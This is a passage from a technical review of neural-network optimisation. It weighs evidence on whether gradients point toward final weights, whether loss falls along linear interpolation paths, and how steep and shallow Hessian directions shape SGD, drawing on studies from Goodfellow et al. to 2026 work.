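The cosines that Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured do allow a comparison, once the number of steps is known. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 256 an epoch takes 196 steps, and the default run of 190 epochs takes 37,240. The baseline at the start is 1/√37,240, or 0.0052. Additional runs with VGG networks and MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier, lasted 400 epochs, or 78,400 steps. ImageNet needs about 5,000 steps per epoch and therefore about 900,000 for the default 180 epochs. (For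 a shorter run of 90 epochs, or 450,000 steps, the baseline would be 0.0015.)

| Run | Steps | Baseline at the start | Baseline halfway | Reported cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 37,240 | 0.0052 | 0.0073 | mostly 0.0075 to 0.02 |
| VGG and MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 78,400 | 0.0036 | 0.0051 | positive, with a few late exceptions |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, equal steps | 900,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | above 0.0018 for most of training (preprint) |
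| ResNet-50, ImageNet, shrinking steps | 900,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0031 | the same |
| Transformer, WikiText-2, batches of 32 | about 37,000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | above 0.05 in the text, at most about 0.04 on the charts |

On CIFAR-10, the measured values range from 0.0075 to 0.02, which is 1.4 to almost 4 times the baseline at the start of the run. The baseline rises during training, reaching the bottom of that range by about epoch 100 and the top with 13 epochs to go. Most of the evidence for something more than a random walk therefore comes from early in the run.

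The ImageNet result looks weaker when the random-walk baseline accounts for step size. In that run, the step size rose for three epochs and then fell toward zero along a cosine curve. A step taken while the step size is large makes up more of the remaining path, so it has a higher cosine with the direction to the endpoint. If the gradients all had the same length, a random walk with this schedule would show a cosine of about 0.0017 after the warm-up, 0.0031 halfway, and 0.006 at epoch 155, where the charts stop. The preprint's floor of 0.0018 is no higher than this baseline for nearly the whole run. The typical cosine may have been well above that floor, but the published numbers aren't enough to show that the ImageNet gradients did better than chance.

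The shape of the ImageNet curve also fits a random walk. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report that the cosine rose throughout training and climbed sharply toward the end, as the baseline does. The few negative values came at the very start, when the step size was tiny and the self-term was weakest.

WikiText-2 is more promising. The number of steps depends on how long a stretch of text the network processes at once. With stretches of 35 tokens, the default in the PyTorch example program the experiment was based on, 20 epochs take about 37,000 steps with batches of 32 and about 4,600 with batches of 256. The baselines are then 0.005 and 0.015, respectively. A cosine of 0.04, near the top of the charts, would be about 8 times the first baseline and 3 times the second. The runs used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. Adam's steps aren't parallel to the gradient,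 which generally makes the self-term smaller and the true baseline lower.

This may also be why Adam gave lower cosines than SGD on CIFAR-10. Guille-Escuret and colleagues propose a different but compatible explanation, that Adam travels further along flat directions, and they found that it did cover a greater distance.

Larger batches also gave higher cosines in their data, roughly in proportion to the square root of the batch size. This may be because averaging over more examples reduces the noise in the gradient. But for a fixed number of epochs, a batch four times as large also means a quarter as many steps, which alone doubles the baseline. On CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 raises the baseline from 0.0026 to 0.0073. So the same scaling would appear even if the gradients contained no information about the end point.

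### A random walk with drift

The cosine on CIFAR-10 stayed roughly level for most of training, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues point to this as a difference from a random walk, whose cosine must rise. A slightly richer model helps to judge the argument. Suppose that each step has a random part of length 1 and a small steady part of length *δ*, always in the same direction. Over *r* steps the random parts add up to a distance of √*r* and the steady parts to *rδ*. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

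alignment cosine² ≈ *δ*² + 1/*r*.

The baseline and the drift contribute separately to the squared cosine, so subtracting 1/*r* and taking the square root gives an estimate of the drift, *δ*. For a cosine of 0.01 at the start of the CIFAR-10 run, *δ* is about 0.0085. A drift of less than 1% of a step's length would be too small to notice in any single step, but over the whole run it would carry the weights 318 step lengths, compared with 193 for the random parts.

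With this drift, the cosine would rise from 0.010 at the start to 0.011 halfway through the run and 0.018 with a tenth of the run left. Without drift, it would be 0.005, 0.007 and 0.016 at the same points. A level cosine in the first half favours drift, but the two curves differ less in shape than the argument implies, and the size of the early cosine distinguishes them better.

Runs of 100, 190 and 280 epochs on CIFAR-10 had fairly similar cosines until they neared their ends. The random-walk baseline at the start would be 1.7 times as high for the shortest run as for the longest. The similarity is also what we would expect from a steady drift, but the paper describes it in words and gives no figures.

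Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, found drift by a different method. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They proved that two directions capture most of the movement of a random walk in many dimensions. Researchers had seen the same pattern when they used PCA to plot training runs, and it had looked like evidence that training follows a simple, directed path. For a random walk, in the limit of many steps and even more dimensions, component number *k* accounts for a fraction 6/(*π*²*k*²) of the variance, so the first accounts for about 61% and the first two for about 76%. Plotted against each other, the components trace smooth, regular curves, although every step is random.

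They then recorded the weights of a 50-layer ResNet during 150,000 steps of training on ImageNet. From the second principal component on, the variances generally matched those of a random walk. The first component's variance was much larger than a random walk would give, especially at the end of training. They described the result as a random walk with a large drift, and concluded that the network moves in a consistent direction over fairly long stretches. Their method avoids the self-term because it doesn't use the final weights as a target. The result suggests that drift exists on ImageNet, even though the cosines reported for that dataset can't establish it.

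If a run keeps drifting in the same direction, its early gradients point toward every later position on the path, so the drift doesn't show that they point toward a particular optimum. Zhou and colleagues repeated their star-convexity test with the weights at epochs 60, 80, 100 and 120 as the target, when the loss was already close to zero. The condition held for each target after the initial phase. They took this as reassurance that the result didn't depend on the choice of target. It also means that the early gradients didn't single out one of these solutions.

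Kleinberg and colleagues found something similar when they trained small networks with a step size of 0.1, then branched off at different epochs and continued for 150 more epochs with a smaller step size. Later branches ended in better minima, further from the starting point. The gradients along the whole path to each minimum had pointed toward that minimum. The timing of the cut in step size determined which minimum the network reached, and no one could have predicted that timing from the early gradients.

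Regular alignment does not guarantee a good solution either. Guille-Escuret and colleagues compared a double-width ResNet with a four-layer fully connected network that had a similar number of weights. The fully connected network was far less accurate, but its cosines were more regular. On ImageNet, doubling the width of the ResNets had little effect on the cosine, so the measurements show no sign of the near-linear behaviour that theory predicts for extremely wide networks.

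### Two artificial losses

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also built two loss functions to show that their procedure can produce negative cosines. One trains a linear model to keep its outputs below their targets:

*L*(*w*) = Σ max(0, *w* · *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

It is convex, but the batches make its gradients very noisy. The other has no noise but a great many bumps:

*L*(*w*) = ‖*w*‖² + 100 Σ sin²(*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ).

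On both functions, the cosines varied erratically and were often negative, so the procedure doesn't produce positive cosines on every loss. But the random-walk argument applies only when there are many more dimensions than steps, and the paper illustrates both functions as landscapes over two weights. If the experiments also used only a few weights, a random walk in the same space would have given negative cosines too. The examples would be more convincing with millions of weights.

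One of the large networks, VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, had a few negative cosines in the last 5% of training. The random-walk baseline is 0.016 with 3,920 steps left and rises from there, so these values are well below it. A cosine below the baseline means that the later steps, taken together, partly undid the current one.

### Fifty runs and one another's end points

The best answer to the objection is to use a target that the run did not produce. Kleinberg and colleagues, who called the problem a "chicken-and-egg concern", did this with a smaller ResNet and a smaller DenseNet, each with about 10,000 weights. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs, then continued from that point 50 times with different random seeds, for 140 epochs each at a step size of 0.1. The 50 end points were at least 40 units apart. At every epoch of every run, they computed the inner product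 of the gradient with the direction to each of the other runs' end points. Of the 343,000 inner products for the ResNet, 2 were not positive, compared with 0.1% for the DenseNet.

The number 343,000 equals 50 × 49 × 140, the count from pairing each run with the 49 others and leaving out its own end, so the self-term is absent. Independent random walks after the split can't explain this result, because each step would have been as likely to point away from another run's end as toward it, and about 171,500 of the inner products would have been negative.

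The gradients could all have pointed toward one common centre rather than toward 50 separate destinations. Suppose the runs wander around that centre, each at a distance *R* from it and in mutually perpendicular directions. The vector from one run at *A* to another run's end at *B* is then the sum of the vector from *A* to the centre and a perpendicular vector from the centre to *B*. Its inner product with the vector from *A* to the centre is *R*², which is positive for every *B*, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1/√2, or about 0.71. End points 40 units apart would correspond to an *R* of about 28.

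Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that this picture is natural in high dimensions. They studied a random walk with a pull toward a centre, in which each step shrinks the distance from the centre by a fraction *α* and then adds noise. In two or three dimensions the walk keeps returning to the centre, but in a very high-dimensional space it settles at a distance of 1/√(*α*(2 − *α*)) noise steps. It stays there because the noise keeps pushing the weights outward, even though the gradient always points inward. With a pull of 1% per step, for example, the distance is about 7 noise steps.

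The constant step size in the cross-test makes this reading more plausible. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a step size of 0.1 is too large for SGD to settle into a minimum, and that this is why different runs end so far apart. If this reading is right, the gradients carry information about the middle of a region that all 50 runs share, where the run has not yet been, but little or no information about where in that region a given run will stop.

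All the runs continue from the same network, which after 10 epochs may already have entered the region where they will stay. The test therefore can't show whether gradients point toward that region before the network enters it. Hidden neurons are interchangeable, so runs from independent random starts would probably end near similar solutions with the neurons in different orders. A fair comparison would have to match up the neurons first. The networks were also about a hundred times smaller than those in the main experiments.

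The 10 shared epochs also cover the period in which exceptions are most common. The DenseNet inner products on CIFAR-10 and Zhou and colleagues' star-convexity test both failed early in training, when the weights are furthest from where they end up and information about a distant optimum would be most useful.

### Language models and early wrong turns

Some networks clearly start out in the wrong direction. In *Loss landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024) trained a three-layer LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads text one token at a time. They trained it on WikiText-2 and on Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words, and compared the full gradient with the direction to the final weights. On both datasets, the negative gradient pointed away from those weights in the first part of training. Because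 the self-term can only raise the measurement, a negative value is stronger evidence than a positive one of the same size.

Islamov and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the aiming condition. They suggest that the network was not wide enough, or that its starting weights lay outside the region where the condition holds. The condition concerns the nearest solution, not the one that training eventually reaches, so a closer solution might have satisfied it. Still, early in these runs, the gradients did not point toward where training ended. Guille-Escuret and colleagues' transformer had positive cosines on the same WikiText-2 data, so the architecture or the training method must matter.

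Larger language models gave mixed results. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) used the end point of a previous training run as the target. They added up the inner products over the run and divided the sum by the total excess loss. On a convex loss this ratio is at least 1, and a positive value below 1 still allows weaker versions of the standard convergence proofs. They trained each network with two optimisers: SGD with momentum and AdamW (a variant of Adam).

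On CIFAR-10, the ratio stayed above 0.5 with SGD, and AdamW gave values consistent with convexity. The ratio was between 0.1 and 1 for BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. It was negative with both optimisers for GPT-2, which predicts the next token. Tran and colleagues report a similar lack of convexity on ImageNet.

The meaning of these numbers depends on whether the two runs started from the same weights. If they did, the same early steps partly produced the target, and some positive bias remains. If they didn't, a negative total doesn't necessarily mean that the gradients led away from good solutions. The direction to an unrelated target *w*\* is *w*\* − *w*, and in high dimension the gradient is nearly perpendicular to *w*\*, so the sign of the inner product depends mostly on the −*w* part. The inner product is therefore negative whenever training lengthens the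 weight vector. In either case, the ImageNet result fits poorly with the claim that gradients on that dataset almost always point the right way, because the alignment disappeared when Tran and colleagues changed the target and used large batches to approximate the full gradient.

No measurements of this kind on language models seem to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* comes closest, but it compares the total displacements produced by evolution strategies and GRPO and doesn't measure gradients during training. The published alignment cosines for language models come from small transformers trained on Wikipedia text and Penn Treebank, so it remains unknown whether a modern large model's gradients point toward its final weights more than the steps of a random walk point toward its endpoint.

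## Is the straight line from the starting weights to the final weights downhill?

The alignment cosine describes the loss landscape only at points that training visits. Linear interpolation is a test of the ground in between. It takes the starting weights *w*₀ and the final weights *w*₁ of a finished run and computes the loss at evenly spaced points on the straight line between them:

*w*(*α*) = (1 − *α*)*w*₀ + *αw*₁, with *α* going from 0 to 1.

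At *α* = 0 the slope of the resulting curve is ∇*L*(*w*₀) · (*w*₁ − *w*₀), which is the inner product *P* with its sign reversed and the final weights as the target. At the start and at every later point on the line, the curve slopes downhill exactly when the negative gradient there points partly toward *w*₁. One-point convexity would make the loss fall all the way along every straight line to *w*₁, and interpolation checks one of those lines. Training used the gradient at *w*₀ to reach *w*₁ but not the gradients elsewhere on the line, so the self-term that inflates measured cosines affects only the very start of the curve.

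### How often the line goes down

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, measured the loss along this line for seven kinds of model that did well on benchmarks, including fully connected networks for MNIST and an LSTM for Penn Treebank. The loss usually fell smoothly, in a roughly convex curve. For one MNIST network, they checked 200 points along the whole line, then 200 more in each of the first and last 1%, and found no bumps. They concluded that anyone who knew the right direction could train such a network with one coarse search along a line, and that SGD succeeds because these tasks are relatively easy to optimise.

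There were exceptions even then. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 had a wide, low barrier near its starting point, perhaps only because its initial weights were too large. In a generative model of handwritten digits, the line ran through a separate dip where the loss was still high, and SGD's path stayed well away from it.

Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, repeated the test on a much larger collection of networks, computing the training loss at 50 points on each line. The property survived most changes to width, depth and activation function. It often failed with large step sizes, with Adam, and with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over the current batch. These counts of failures follow from the rates they report:

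| Networks | Failures with SGD | Failures with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, no batch normalisation | 4 of 84 | 4 of 60 |
| Two-layer, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, batch normalisation | 40 of 180 | 99 of 130 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-10, batch normalisation | 14 of 26 | 17 of 22 |
| The same ResNets, with blocks that initially pass their input straight through | 0 of 26 | 8 of 30 |

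The totals depend heavily on which step sizes the experimenters tried. For the two-layer networks trained with SGD and batch normalisation, no runs failed at step sizes up to 0.1, but 20 of 24 failed at a step size of 1 and all 16 failed at 3.

Lucas and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for squared loss to fall all the way along the line. As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the network's output on a single training example traces a curve, which the theorem assumes ends at the correct answer. If the curve turns less than 90 degrees in total, the loss on that example keeps falling. To move away from the answer, the curve would have to head at least 90 degrees off the direct route, then turn at least that much to get back. In very wide networks, the loss falls all the way with high probability, because the outputs change almost linearly along the line.

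In their experiments, the line was consistently downhill for networks whose weights moved a short distance, and was less likely to be downhill when the weights moved far. Large step sizes, Adam and batch normalisation all increased the distance moved. Networks without a downhill line were no harder to train, which weakens the idea that SGD works because the line is downhill.

### The plateau in modern image networks

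Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, confirmed the smooth descent for a small fully connected network on MNIST but found a different shape for larger networks. He tested VGG-16 and a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, computing the test loss at 100 points along the line. On CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its initial value for most of the line and fell only near the end. On ImageNet, he detected no fall before the final weights, so the whole improvement happened within the last hundredth of the line. In both ResNets, the loss rose slightly along the way.

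Frankle also drew lines to the final weights from later points in training. Barriers appeared on lines starting after about 16 of 62,560 steps on CIFAR-10 and about 256 of 112,590 on ImageNet. They disappeared when the lines started after about 2,000 steps for the smaller ResNet, 8,000 for VGG-16 and 50,000 for the ImageNet network. If the training loss has these barriers too, it is not one-point convex toward the final weights. The barriers are compatible with the positive cosines that other researchers measured on similar networks, because a cosine gives the slope only at the start of the line, and the loss can fall there and rise later.

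Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, showed how easily the shape of the loss along the line changes within one architecture. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, usually ten times per setting. With a weight decay of 0.0005 the test loss had a long plateau, and with 0.0001 it fell steadily. With little or no weight decay, only some runs had barriers. Of these settings, 0.0005 gave the best test accuracy. The loss also fell steadily when they trained on fewer images, which made the network less accurate, and when they started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which made it more accurate. So the shape of the loss along the line is a poor guide to the quality of the solution.

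They also dispute the role of distance. The loss fell steadily along the line with fixed step sizes of 0.1 and 0.001 but not with 0.01, even though a step size of 0.1 moves the weights furthest. Batch normalisation may explain part of the disagreement. Lucas and colleagues recomputed its running averages at every point on the line, and Vlaar and Frankle found that those averages strongly affect the shape of the loss curve.

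*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the plateau to the way layers multiply. Suppose a network has *r* layers, small initial weights, and biases only in its last layer, which add a constant to each class's score. At a fraction *α* of the way along the line, every layer's weights are about *α* times their final size, so their combined effect on the scores is about *αʳ* times its final size. The biases are added only once, so their effect is *α* times its final size. For small *α* the biases dominate, and the network assigns every input to the class with the largest bias.

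For example, suppose that in the trained network the weights favour the correct class by 20 points and the biases favour another class by 1 point. The correct class wins once 20*αʳ exceeds *α*. This happens 37% of the way along the line with 4 layers, and 82% of the way with 16. Until then, a ten-class network is wrong on 90% of a balanced dataset, the same as guessing.

Biases can differ even when all classes are equally common. In a simplified model, Wang and colleagues prove that the class the network learns last ends up with the largest bias. Their experiments support this explanation, since fully connected networks and VGG-16 had a much shorter plateau in the error, or none, when trained without biases. The loss can stay flat for the simpler reason that *αʳ* is tiny for most of the line. Neither mechanism is related to how hard the network is to train.

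### Why a downhill line is weak evidence

The usual definition of the property requires only that the loss never rises along the line. A loss surface shaped like a perfectly level golf course with one hole would meet this definition, because the line from any point to the hole is flat and then drops. Yet the gradient at the start is zero, so gradient descent would never move. The curves for modern image networks look similar. A fall in the last hundredth of the line confirms that the final weights are good but shows almost nothing about the first gradient.

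A flat start doesn't prove that the gradient lacks direction, either, because the slope along the line depends on the gradient's length as well as its angle to the target. Suppose a network multiplies its input by ten weights and is trained to output 1 when its input is 1. All ten weights start at 0.1, and the solution has them all at 1. Halfway along the line, each weight is 0.55, but the output is only 0.0025 and the squared loss is still 0.995. The curve is almost level at the start because each entry of the gradient is only about −2 × 10⁻⁹. But the entries are all equal, so the negative gradient points exactly at the solution, with a cosine of 1. We would need to measure the cosine to tell this case from the golf course.

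Downhill lines also lead to solutions that the run never approached. Lucas and colleagues trained ten classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and drew lines from every starting point to every final one. None of these lines had a barrier, though the lines between the final points did. In a small test, they also trained RoBERTa, a language model, twice on Esperanto text, and both starting points had downhill lines to both solutions. A downhill line therefore doesn't show that the first gradient points more toward the solution training will reach than toward others.

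Moving along any of these lines gradually replaces random weights with trained ones, so it would be unsurprising if this usually lowered the loss, wherever the random weights came from. Vlaar and Frankle found an exception on a dataset of points arranged in spirals. The loss rose above its starting level on the way to the solution, and it rose even higher on lines from unrelated starting points.

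### The path that training takes

SGD does not follow the straight line. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted how far a run on MNIST had moved along the line against its distance from the line. The plot was a neat arc, but a random walk in many dimensions gives the same arc, so we can learn little about training from its shape.

*The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (Singh, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how early the direction settles. The researchers treated the weights at each epoch as an arrow from the origin and computed the cosine between every pair of arrows. For a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, the average cosine was 0.764. The angle between the current and initial weights stopped growing at around epoch 30, although the weights kept moving. From then on, each epoch's movement was usually at an obtuse angle to the previous epoch's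 movement, and so partly reversed it.

Epoch 30 is also when this training recipe cuts the step size by a factor of ten, so the schedule may account for some of the settling. A steadier direction isn't necessarily better. Without momentum and weight decay, the average cosine rose to 0.979 but accuracy fell by about 8%.

Measuring from the origin also matters, because every arrow then includes the initial weights. Suppose the initial weights form an arrow of length 10, and training moves the weights by 5 in a perpendicular direction and then by 5 in a third direction, perpendicular to both. The cosine between the weights after the first movement and the weights after the second is 0.91. The cosines between arrows can therefore be high even when the path turns sharply.

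This affects comparisons between language models of different sizes. Singh and colleagues examined saved versions of the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and found that the direction from the origin to the weights changed less in the larger models. They also prove that in the limit of infinite width, the weights must stay aligned with their initial values even when the network learns new features. The angle may therefore be smaller in a larger model only because the initial weights make up more of each arrow from the origin to the weights.

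Their freezing experiment is more direct evidence of early settling. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, varying when they froze everything except the 1,376 adjustable numbers in its batch normalisation layers, about 0.5% of the total. Freezing from the start gave 54.8% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for full training. Freezing at about epoch 40 brought accuracy within 2 points of full training. So the other 99.5% of the weights were nearly good enough after a quarter of the training, but not at the start.

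More recent work on language models measures movement from the start of a training stage, which avoids the problem with the origin. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answers. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time and computed *R*², the share of the weight's variation that the line explains. More than 70% of the weights had an *R*² above 0.7. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, *R*² centred on about 0.4. A random walk with no trend would average about 0.44, so only the reinforcement learning result is clear evidence of a steady direction.

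Even there, the early direction predicts the later weights only imperfectly. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, a 2026 paper on extrapolating such runs, fitted a straight path to the first 75 steps of one run and extended it to step 500. The directional similarity between the predicted and actual weights fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and the prediction overshot the distance by a factor of 2.7. These runs began with a pretrained model that could already do much of the task, so they provide little evidence about the gradient at a random start.

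The straight line between two language models can also cross a loss barrier. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports no barrier between base models and their instruction-tuned versions in the Qwen, Mistral and Llama models it tested. But when a small Qwen model had gone through extensive further training on code or mathematics, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along the line, enough to ruin a language model. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms.) The experiment measured the loss for predicting text, which instruction tuning does not directly minimise, so it tests for barriers but not for whether the training objective decreases along the line.

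### Convex at close range

A loss landscape can have barriers over long distances and still look convex over the length of a step. Yunis (2026) tested this in his doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, with experiments that first appeared in a 2022 workshop paper. At a given point in training, he computed two possible SGD updates from different batches, then compared the loss halfway between the two resulting settings of the weights with the average of their losses. In a convex landscape, the loss at the midpoint is never higher than the average.

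He repeated the test on LeNet-5 (an early image classifier) and a 20-layer ResNet, both trained on CIFAR-10, and on a network that reconstructs a recording of Bach. Throughout training, the midpoint was almost always better. The loss nearly always curved downward in some direction, but only slightly compared with its strongest upward curvature.

The loss midway between two nearby points is lower than the average of their losses whenever the loss curves upward along the line between them. Two updates from the same weights differ only because of batch noise, so Yunis's test measures curvature along that noise, not along the direction to any solution. Frankle trained a ResNet of the same depth and, for much of the first 2,000 steps, found barriers between its current weights and its final weights. Yunis's test would have shown nothing unusual during that period.

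Yunis also studied the later part of training. He trained a network for a while, split the run into many branches with different batch orders, and sampled random mixtures of the branches' final weights. If the split came late enough, the mixtures nearly always had a lower loss than the nearest branch's final weights, whereas moving from those weights in a random direction almost always raised the loss. The step sizes were constant, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' experiment with fifty runs. The result supports the suggestion that runs with constant step sizes wander around a common centre, and it also indicates that the loss is lower toward that centre.

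Branches ended in the same region if they split after an early point in training, often before the loss had halved. Yunis chose these image classifiers partly because runs that split at the starting weights end in solutions with a barrier between them. Those runs have the same full gradient at the first step because they start from the same weights, so that gradient can't determine which of the two regions a run will reach. The order of the batches early in training must help determine it.

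## Why does most of the gradient point elsewhere, and what does that mean for step size?

The weak alignments in real networks don't have to come from traps or barriers. A smooth convex bowl with a single lowest point has them too if it is much steeper in one direction than in another. Take the loss

*L*(*x*, *y*) = ½(100*x*² + *y*²),

which curves 100 times as sharply along *x* as along *y*. At (1, 10) the gradient is (100, 10), so the negative gradient runs almost entirely along *x*, while the minimum lies almost entirely along *y*. The inner product is 200, twice the loss, so the aiming condition holds as it does for any quadratic bowl. But the gradient has length 100.5 and the minimum is 10.05 away, so the alignment cosine is only 200/1,010, or 0.198. The angle is about 79 degrees.

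The condition number *κ* is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, here 100. In a quadratic bowl the cosine can fall as low as

2√*κ* / (1 + *κ*),

and it does so when the weights are √*κ* times as far from the minimum along the shallowest direction as along the steepest. The point (1, 10) is one of these worst cases. With a condition number of a million, the worst cosine is 0.002. Even a convex loss can therefore have gradients nearly perpendicular to the goal, and a cosine of 0.01 in a real network is no evidence of a complicated landscape.

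The cosine also depends on the step size. From (1, 10), a step with *η* = 0.01 leads to (0, 9.9), and from there on the gradient points exactly at the minimum. But the slope along *y* is so gentle that each step removes only 1% of the distance, and after 100 steps the minimum is still 3.66 away. With *η* = 2/101 (about 0.0198), the first step overshoots the valley floor and lands at (−0.98, 9.80). The cosine is again 0.198 there and after every later step. Yet this run is 1.36 from the minimum after 100 steps, because its step size is almost twice as large. If *η* is above 0.02, the *x* coordinate grows with every step and the run diverges. The steepest curvature therefore limits the step size, and the shallowest determines how long training takes at that step size.

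*Gradient Extremals, Talwegs, Valleys, and Directional Alignment for Generic Gradient Descent* (Bégout, Bolte and colleagues, 2026) proves that late alignment also happens outside quadratic bowls. With infinitesimal steps, almost every run near a minimum eventually approaches it along its shallowest direction, so the cosine tends to 1. The proof assumes that the curvatures at the minimum are all different and nonzero, so it doesn't cover networks whose solutions form connected valleys. Alignment can also be very slow if the smallest curvatures are close together or close to zero.

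### Steep directions and shallow ones

A network's steep directions come from its Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions that correspond to *x* and *y* in the bowl, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. A classifier's Hessian typically has about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes, and many more small ones.

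In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured how much of the gradient's squared length lies in these few steep directions. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, and a convolutional network and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. In all three, the fraction started small and rose close to 1 early in training. The MNIST network has about 90,000 weights, so ten directions chosen at random would contain only about 0.01% of the squared length. As a group, the steep directions changed little after about the first 100 steps. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen almost entirely within them.

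For a wider range of networks, they used a test that takes less compute, the cosine between the gradient and the Hessian-gradient product. A random direction within the steep group would score about 0.87, and an unrestricted random direction far less. The networks scored from 0.86 to 0.99. Even networks with nothing general to learn, because their labels were random, scored 0.86, so a gradient that lies mostly in steep directions does not show that a network is learning anything useful.

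In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the suggestion by removing parts of the update. They used SGD to train three small networks: a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Once the gradient lay almost entirely in the steep directions, they began keeping only part of each update. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the steep part, but fell as fast as with ordinary SGD when they kept only the shallow part, even though this discarded most of every update. The convolutional network was only about 53% accurate at the switch, so the effect wasn't caused by training being nearly finished.

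A model with two weights reproduces the effect. Song and colleagues took the loss ½(1000*x*² + *y*²) and split it into two batches by adding 100*xy* to one and subtracting it from the other. They started at (1, 1) with a step size of 0.0001. Full gradient descent soon reaches the valley floor, where *x* is almost zero, and follows it toward the minimum. The cosine between its steps and the direction to the minimum is then close to 1. SGD takes nearly the same path, but each batch pushes the weights slightly off the floor, typically by about 0.023 while *y* is still close to 1. There, the full gradient is about 23 along *x* and 1 along *y*, and its cosine with the direction to the minimum is about 0.07.

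On average, each step down the wall reduces the loss by about 0.05, and the noise then adds the same amount back. Movement along the floor reduces the loss by only 0.0001 per step, but the noise doesn't undo it. An update restricted to the steep direction therefore produces no lasting reduction in the loss.

The real networks behaved the same way. The steep part of the gradient almost vanished as soon as Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full gradient descent with a small step size, and it returned when they switched back. A low alignment cosine may therefore mainly reflect how far noise has lifted the weights off the floor, even when researchers compute the gradient from all the training data.

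Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, analyse the effect for quadratic losses with Gaussian noise. They prove that, for a range of step sizes, steep-only updates raise the expected loss while shallow-only updates lower it. If the steep curvatures are much larger than the shallow ones, this range exists for almost any degree of alignment. They also prove that, with a constant step size and a distant start, the steep share of the gradient first falls as the weights come down the walls, and later settles at a high level. Their theory assumes that the steep directions remain a fixed proportion of all directions as the dimension grows. Song and colleagues' networks had only 2 or 10 steep directions, so the theory is better support for the mechanism than for the size of the effect.

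### A river at the bottom of the valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, propose a similar picture for language models, in which a river winds along the bottom of a steep-sided valley. On the river, the gradient lies along the flattest direction, and the loss falls slowly downstream. They prove that gradient descent follows the river at a pace proportional to the step size. SGD bounces between the hillsides, which raises the loss by an amount also proportional to the step size.

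This can make the loss misleading. Suppose that two runs start on the river, that each step lowers the loss along the river by *η*, and that the bouncing adds 1,000*η*. After 500 steps with *η* = 0.01, movement along the river has lowered the loss by 5 but the bouncing adds 10, so the loss is 5 above its starting level. With *η* = 0.001, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, so the loss is only 0.5 above. The second run looks better, but the first is ten times further downstream. If we now cut the step size almost to zero in both runs, the bouncing dies away and the loss falls to 5 below its starting level in the first run, compared with 0.5 below in the second.

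Some language model developers use a schedule with this shape, called warmup-stable-decay. They hold the step size constant for most of the run and then reduce it quickly. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and sharply at the end. In the river picture, the sharp fall mostly reveals progress made earlier in the run.

Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They saved the model after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens of training at a constant step size and measured the loss on the straight line between the two versions. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite hillsides. When they instead reduced the step size over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line. Both results fit the valley picture, but the dip would also appear if the model were wandering around a common centre, as Kleinberg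 and colleagues' fifty image classifiers may have done. The theorem for SGD is also narrower than the picture, because it assumes a straight river with no noise along it.

The steep sides may come from uncertainty in the text. Wen and colleagues invented a language in which a resident's name follows each city's name. They prove that, at the optimum, each city contributes a total curvature of 1 − Σ*p*², where the *p* are the probabilities of its residents' names. A city where 99% of residents have one name and 1% have another contributes about 0.02, whereas a city with ten equally common names contributes 0.9. Predictable facts therefore correspond to shallow directions. The model learned the predictable names while the learning rate was constant and improved on the uncertain ones as it decayed. If real text works the same way, much of the gradient at any moment concerns words that no model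 could predict with certainty.

### Training at the edge of stability

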